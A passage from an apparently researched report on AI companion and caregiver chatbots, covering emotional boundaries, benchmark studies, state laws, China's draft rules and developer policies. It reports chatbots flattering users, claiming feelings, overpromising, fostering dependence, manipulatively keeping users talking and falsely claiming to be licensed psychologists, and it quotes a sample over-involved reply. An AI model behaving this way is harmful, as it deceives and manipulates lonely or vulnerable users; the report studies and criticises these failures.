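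These are good objections to limits that withdraw help, but they have much less force against limits on false claims, since a chatbot that never says "I love you" can still answer at three in the morning. A defender of companion apps might reply that the claim is itself the comfort, and that adults can enjoy it knowing it is fiction, as novel readers do. Perhaps they can in an app they use only for that. But a patient also needs to believe an AI caregiver when it says that taking their tablets matters. If it says soothing things whether or not they are true, the patient can't tell which of its statements to trust.

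### One message, three replies

A widower who talks to an AI caregiver most evenings writes, "You're the only one who understands me." He has mentioned before that his sister's calls tire him. Here are three possible replies:

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Over-involved | "That means the world to me. I get you in a way other people can't, and I'll always be here. Tell me more about tonight." |
| Cold | "I am an AI and cannot form relationships. If you are struggling, please contact a mental health professional." |
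| Warm with a limit | "It's good that writing here helps, and it sounds lonely to feel that nobody else gets it. I only know what you type, though, and your sister knew your wife for years. What happens when you try to talk to her about it?" |

In the over-involved reply, the system claims to have a feeling, makes a promise nobody can keep and agrees that other people are inferior, all phrased as a compliment. He would probably like this reply best. Everything in the cold reply may be true, but it answers his affection by treating him as a problem to hand to someone else.

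In the warm reply, the chatbot accepts what he said about being lonely, corrects the part that is wrong, and mentions his sister without telling him to call her. The question at the end matters because he may have a reason for avoiding her. If she tells him to cheer up, for example, he and the chatbot could work out what he would like her to say instead. If he says she has died or they no longer speak, the chatbot should drop the suggestion and ask who else knew his wife. If he hints at suicide, it should ask him about it directly and help him reach someone.

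The right reply also depends on what came before. If he writes this once, after a helpful conversation, he is mostly saying thanks, but it is a warning sign if he writes it every week while his sister gradually stops calling.

### How models reply to messages like his

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested how four models respond to messages about AI companionship. They read 53 detailed Reddit posts on the subject and listed things that users say and do, such as naming the chatbot, confiding in it about grief or preferring it to people. Three language models turned the list into 368 test messages. Each of the four models answered every message once, and another model, Qwen-3, labeled the answers. Some labels mark behavior that encourages companionship, such as flattery, claimed feelings and attempts to keep the user talking. Others mark limits, such as refusing a human role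 or suggesting human help.

Four models gave rather different answers to a user who felt that only the chatbot truly understood them. Google's Gemma-3 wrote that the message "really brightens my day", adding "in a manner of speaking". OpenAI's o3-mini replied, "I'm always ready to listen", but added that the user deserved care from people around them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was glad to help and encouraged the user to look after their human relationships. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a friendly reply that mentioned professional counselors.

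All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set limits, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. These results are hard to interpret because some good practice is labeled as a fault. A follow-up question can be labeled as an attempt to keep the user talking, so the warm reply to the widower might score worse for asking about his sister.

When users spoke of love or friendship, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four models to refuse a human role and to point them toward other people. When users revealed that they were lonely, grieving or unwell, it set as few limits as Gemma-3, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that limits weaken as users become more vulnerable, which is when users need those limits most. All four models could evidently explain what they were, since they did so when a user claimed that the chatbot was growing or learning.

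### CompanionBench

Liu and colleagues tested 28 models in 20-turn conversations with simulated users. Each model talked to 500 users in English and 500 in Chinese. The researchers trained the simulator on real users' messages and gave each simulated user private matters to reveal only if the chatbot earned its trust. If the chatbot lectured or rushed, the user became guarded again. Three AI judges from different companies scored ten skills from 1 to 10, and the researchers adjusted the results for how strict each judge was.

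The judges' instructions for the "boundaries and safety" skill resemble the nurses' continuum. A chatbot can get the lowest mark for overpromising or fostering dependence, and also for a cold "I'm just an AI, please consult a professional". To get the highest mark, it has to keep the limit while being warm.

| Model | Overall score, English | Overall score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.27 | 8.34 |
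| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.24 | 8.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.06 | 8.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.48 | 7.12 |
| MiniMax M2-her (built for role-play) | 6.56 | 5.72 |
| GPT-4o | 5.83 | 5.54 |
| Doubao character model, older version (built for role-play) | 4.28 | 5.46 |

GPT-4o came second to last in both languages, although many people mourned it when OpenAI withdrew it. Liu and colleagues may have tested a different version from the one those users knew, and their simulated users had no history with the model. Still, the result suggests that people can become very attached to a chatbot that supports them rather poorly. The models built for role-play also did badly, though they should be the most convincing characters.

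Nearly every model scored well on boundaries and safety, with scores from 7.56 to above 9.4. Yet overpromising was the most common of the faults that Liu and colleagues class as most serious. Both results can be true because the judges gave one boundary score for a whole conversation, so a chatbot that declined to diagnose anyone and stayed polite could make one rash promise and lose few points. The researchers also calculated a final score from 0 to 1, deducting 0.5 for each of the most serious faults and less for milder ones. These deductions lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.780 to 0.548 and the weakest model's from 0.395 to 0.017.

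Models were worst at helping people manage their emotions and at challenging them when they needed it. Liu and colleagues say the models generally offered warmth in place of real support. They didn't include human counselors for comparison, so the study doesn't show how a good therapist would score. They also ran the models without extended reasoning and left out minors and people in acute crisis, for whom mistakes about limits would matter most.

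The two tests don't fully agree on what counts as a good limit. INTIMA counts it as a limit when a model mentions that it is a program, but CompanionBench treats this as a minor fault when nothing in the conversation prompted it. A chatbot trained to do well on one test might therefore do slightly worse on the other. The widower's case suggests that each test is partly right, since the reminder helps him when it bears on what he has just said and otherwise interrupts him.

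### Fifteen risks in therapy sessions

Iftikhar and colleagues at Brown University asked human practitioners to judge language models as counselors. For 18 months they observed seven peer counselors, trained in cognitive behavioral therapy, who wrote instructions meant to make the models good counselors. The peer counselors tested these instructions in 110 sessions, playing the client themselves, and discussed the results every week. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real transcripts.

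The researchers drew 15 risks from these judgments and matched them to professional ethics codes. The risks fall under five headings: ignoring the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, discrimination, and poor handling of danger. Besides false friendship and abandonment, practitioners saw long replies that turned sessions into lectures and replies that agreed with harmful beliefs. When one client said she felt that her father wished she had never been born, the model called this a heavy burden and didn't question whether it was true.

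The study shows that careful instructions did not prevent these failures, but it gives no failure rates or scores for individual models. The models included GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, all now well out of date. In the simulated sessions, each model wrote the next reply in a conversation between a client and a human counselor. The client's later messages responded to the counselor, so these sessions can't show how a client would have reacted to the model.

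Evidence on newer models is patchy. The most recent models in CompanionBench are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The 2026 sycophancy test covered newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but a model could do well on that test and still promise users that it will always be there.

### What a short test misses

INTIMA examines a single reply, and CompanionBench examines 20 turns with a simulated user who is new to the chatbot. Only about 2% of the chatbot replies in CompanionBench earned enough trust for the simulated users to share their deepest concerns. A message like the widower's usually comes after months of conversation, when the user has much more to lose.

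Rare faults also add up over a long relationship. Suppose a chatbot promises to be there forever in one conversation out of 100. An operator who tested 500 conversations would find about five such promises and might think that acceptable. But if the chance is the same each night, a patient who talks to the chatbot every night for a year has a 97% chance of hearing the promise at least once (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.97), and she may remember it long after she has forgotten the other conversations.

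Several of the limits can't be tested in one sitting. A tester has to wait to see which messages the chatbot sends unprompted, whether a reminder service turns into a confidant, and what the chatbot does with a year-old memory. Kirk and colleagues note that most research on how people relate to computers has used single sessions, and they call for studies of real use over time.

An operator could begin by sending the chatbot the widower's sentence in the first week of a simulated relationship and again after three months, when he no longer mentions the sister. A good clinician would answer differently the second time. The models in INTIMA, which were given only the message itself, used much the same supportive tone for a casual friendship as for an intense attachment.

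## What limits have lawmakers, professions and developers set?

Lawmakers have mostly regulated chatbot behavior that an inspector can check in a single session, such as whether a chatbot claims to be a psychologist and how it responds when someone mentions suicide. Hardly any laws require operators to find out how their chatbots treat a lonely user after three months of use.

Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states this year. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), a survey of legislation for the app maker Veisund, reports that there is no federal statute. American patients' protection therefore depends on which state they live in.

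### Who may offer therapy

Illinois passed the first strict law on AI in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, keep notes and draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. They need a client's written consent to use AI on recorded sessions, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy.

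Under the Illinois act, a therapist in Chicago can't let a chatbot tell her client "That sounds frightening" between sessions, but the client can probably get the same reply from ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer as therapy. The act most restricts supervised therapy chatbots such as Therabot, even though Therabot has been tested in a randomized trial, and may barely affect the general assistants that most people use. Its definition of therapy includes any service to "improve" a person's mental health, so the state could try to apply it to a companion app, though the app's maker would presumably answer that it sells companionship. The act also covers only mental and behavioral health, so it wouldn't protect a woman asking a chatbot about her transplanted kidney. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly proposes a limited exemption for research, which suggests that some legislators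 think the original act went too far.

Other states chose different targets. These four laws were all in force by July 2026:

| State | Main rule | In force | Enforcement, per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | August 2025 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, up to $10,000 |
| Nevada | No company may present AI as a therapist or doctor, or program it specifically for mental health care | July 2025 | Division of Public and Behavioral Health, up to $15,000 |
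| Utah | Mental health chatbots may operate, but must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | May 2025 | Division of Consumer Protection, up to $2,500 |
| Tennessee | No one may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 | $5,000 under consumer protection law; individuals may also sue |

Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" may not cover a general assistant that people happen to confide in. Utah exempts tools that offer only scripted material, such as guided meditations, and gives companies a defense against some claims if they file a safety policy. Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word in a law that took effect on 22 June 2026, and Moen reports that Vermont passed its own version the same month.

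Published lists of these laws differ. Moen counts six states. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count at least eight, including Utah, Maine and Delaware, but put Colorado's law in a separate group about companion chatbots. The lists differ partly because Moen omitted any law he couldn't read on an official site, and partly because it is unclear what counts as a "ban". Tennessee is on all three lists, but its law is one sentence about advertising, and a company that called its product a wellness coach might comply without changing its software.

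### California's veto, and the case against bans

California came close to adopting the Illinois approach with Senate Bill 903, which would have stopped companies from offering therapy through companion chatbots. *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the bill would also have barred AI from interacting independently with clients or detecting their emotions. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

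*California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that Newsom thought the bill's restrictions too broad, particularly a requirement that clinicians directly approve routine screening decisions. The bill would have let an AI score a depression questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the score. TechNet, which represents technology companies, had objected to the same requirement. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) quotes its argument that every county in California is short of behavioral health workers and that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. A health workers' union, by contrast, had complained to regulators that the insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente used an algorithm to decide how urgently patients needed mental health care.

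The objection about access applies well beyond screening. People who are lonely, uninsured or facing months on a waiting list may have nothing if the law takes away their chatbot, because they don't have the option of a good therapist. Newsom made a similar argument in October 2025 when he vetoed a bill on children's access to chatbots. Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* quotes his fear that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

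Supporters of SB 903 replied that a bad substitute can be worse than none. The head of the California Behavioral Health Association warned that chatbots could give wrong information and mishandle crises. Joy Alafia, who directs the state's association of marriage and family therapists, said in a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that chatbots may validate people instead of guiding them. Supporters can also point out that laws like the one in Illinois penalize companies and clinicians, and that lonely people remain free to type whatever they like into a general assistant.

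But that last point supports the critics. If the ban leads a depressed man to switch from a program designed by clinicians to an unsupervised one, it has probably made him less safe. He is safer if he sees a therapist instead, but the Illinois act does nothing to provide one. This objection mostly doesn't apply to rules on conduct, such as a ban on posing as a doctor, because they leave the chatbot available.

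Regulators could test a program before allowing it to offer treatment, instead of banning all such programs or leaving them unregulated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices, including software meant to treat a disease. In November 2025 it asked an advisory committee how to assess generative AI devices for mental health, using as one example a chatbot that a doctor might prescribe to adults with major depression. It had not authorized any such device by then. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so a companion app can avoid the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements by saying it offers friendship. When the Woebot app closed, its founder blamed the cost of meeting regulators' requirements.

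### Claims to be human or licensed

A second group of laws covers companion chatbots whether or not anyone calls them therapy. Tobey and colleagues found such laws in twelve states. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, while Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington follow in 2027. The two best-known work like this:

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
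|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Telling users that it is AI | When a reasonable person might think it human; every three hours for known minors | At the start and every three hours, for everyone |
| Suicidal users | Operator must have a protocol, publish it, and refer users to crisis services | Operator must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services |
| Main exemptions | Customer service and other business uses, limited video-game characters, simple voice assistants | Customer service, research and technical tools, internal business uses |
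| Enforcement | Injured users may sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |

All twelve laws require some form of this notice, but only Washington's requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling users of any age that it is human. Reminders are easy to add, but such a label did not weaken the chatbot's influence in the British experiment on political persuasion.

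A chatbot that falsely claims to be licensed is dangerous because a patient who believes it may stop looking for a real clinician. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a character called "Psychologist", available to anyone in a few clicks, that presents itself as an expert in "empathy". In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate Character.AI and Meta, arguing that such characters amounted to practicing medicine without a license. Pennsylvania has since sued Character.AI over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals.

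These cases are simpler to prove than the wrongful-death claim in *Garcia*, in which a family has to show what a boy would have done without the chatbot. An investigator needs a transcript and the state's register of psychologists to prove that a chatbot falsely claimed to be licensed. The company's best defense is that users write the characters and a disclaimer marks them as fiction. But a frightened patient who asks whether the psychologist is real and is told yes has good reason to ignore the disclaimer.

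Since January 2026, California has banned AI products from implying that a licensed human provides their care, and its licensing boards can enforce the ban. Three months later, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) noted that concerns remained despite recent legislation. Colorado's law will be broader than most, covering false claims to be a dietitian or an attorney as well as a health care provider.

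### Crises

All twelve companion laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct users to help. Some also cover eating disorders, violence toward others or severe emotional crises. A phone number is often a poor answer, for example to someone who has already called the crisis line and writes again an hour later. Oregon's law requires "additional intervention", based on clinical best practices, for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to escalate repeated or severe warnings, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts.

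A crisis protocol would still miss the girl who skips her leukemia tablets and the widower whose sister has stopped calling, because neither says anything alarming.

### Attachment

Several states restrict how a chatbot may foster attachment, but nearly always for minors only. All the laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, except New York's and Rhode Island's, require extra safeguards for young users. Operators must generally take reasonable measures against points and rewards that prolong use, and against emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions.

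California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, can sue. The package of laws signed that day also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). In late October, New York enacted wider restrictions on how companion chatbots may behave with children, according to Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

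It is sensible for lawmakers to start by protecting children, since adults may choose whom they talk to and courts are wary of restricting what adults read. But an age limit doesn't fit the evidence well, because the chatbot Jessie's manipulative farewells kept adults talking. Next year, an app that pleads with a 17-year-old not to leave may break the law in several states, while the same plea to an adult will remain legal unless a general consumer protection law applies.

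China's internet regulator took a broader view in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to make users of any age dependent or to replace human company. Providers would have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, let users leave without obstruction, and have a person take over the conversation if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. They could not imitate an older user's relatives, which would rule out a chatbot that played the wife of a man with dementia. The draft has drawbacks that the American laws avoid. Human takeover means that staff can read the conversation, and patients may confide less in a service that the state supervises closely. The two-hour rule is also crude, as is any rule based on counting hours.

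### Guidance for clinicians

Professional bodies can regulate their members but not software companies, so their guidance affects AI caregivers mostly through the clinicians who recommend them. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association recommended against relying on chatbots or wellness apps in place of psychotherapy. It also called for safeguards against unhealthy dependence on these tools. Few legislatures had considered such safeguards for adults.

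The most practical document is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), which the Kansas board that licenses therapists also hosts on its website. It advises therapists who recommend a chatbot to first assess the patient's relationship with technology, explain the risks and obtain consent, then to keep monitoring the conversations and have a plan for when the service fails. It lists "over-immersion" among the risks for patients, and its uses for AI include homework between sessions and talk therapy delivered by a bot. Some of the conduct it treats as careful practice in Utah could bring a therapist a $10,000 penalty in Illinois.

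The guidance applies only when a licensed therapist has recommended or prescribed the chatbot to a current patient. Most people choose their own chatbot, and many never tell their therapist. Clinicians could learn about more of this use by asking every new patient about chatbots, as they already ask about alcohol.

### What developers promise

Developers' policies address adult dependence more directly than most laws do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. The company accepts that people will rely on Claude for emotional support, and wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A man who has Claude phone the pharmacy might endorse that if he is busy, but not if he is becoming too anxious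 to phone anyone himself.

The constitution also addresses conflicts of interest. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against the basic interests of the people using it. Claude should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, even when playing a character.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. Its examples cover loneliness and closeness to the assistant. The Spec also bars the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, a welcome limit now that the company sells advertising.

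As written, these policies are closer to clinical boundaries than any American statute is. But a developer writes its own policy, can rewrite it, and decides whether a model has complied. The tests of replies to vulnerable users also showed that training doesn't reliably produce the conduct the policies describe. And a companion app built on a model with downloadable weights doesn't have to follow any developer's policy. In the last days of September, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, executives of the leading AI companies met President Trump to endorse self-regulation. Regulators could use published policies for oversight if they treated them as promises to consumers and penalized companies that broke them.

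### What the rules leave out

Rules on conflicts of interest are scattered. Utah bars companies from selling the information of people who use mental health chatbots and from using what they type to target ads. California's AB 1979 puts health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. Neither law would stop a chatbot from using conversation that seems honest to keep a recovered patient subscribed.

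These laws address families almost entirely by giving parents controls. A mother can use these controls to limit screen time, but they don't settle whether a hospital's AI caregiver should tell her that her child has missed medication. The laws help even less when a daughter shares an assistant with her father who has dementia, since both are adults and neither is the other's guardian.

Enforcement is weakest against harm that develops slowly, such as dependence. New York's attorney general can quickly test whether a chatbot says it is human and look up its crisis protocol. A Californian can sue under SB 243, but she must first realize that a companion chatbot she is fond of has injured her. The Illinois department can investigate a suspected violation without a complaint, but the act does not cover dependence.

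The largest omission in these limits is how a service should end. China's draft would have required providers to tell users before withdrawing a service, and under Utah's guidance, therapists should plan for interruptions. But none of the duties that Tobey and colleagues found in the twelve companion laws would require an operator to give even the week's notice that Soulmate's users had.
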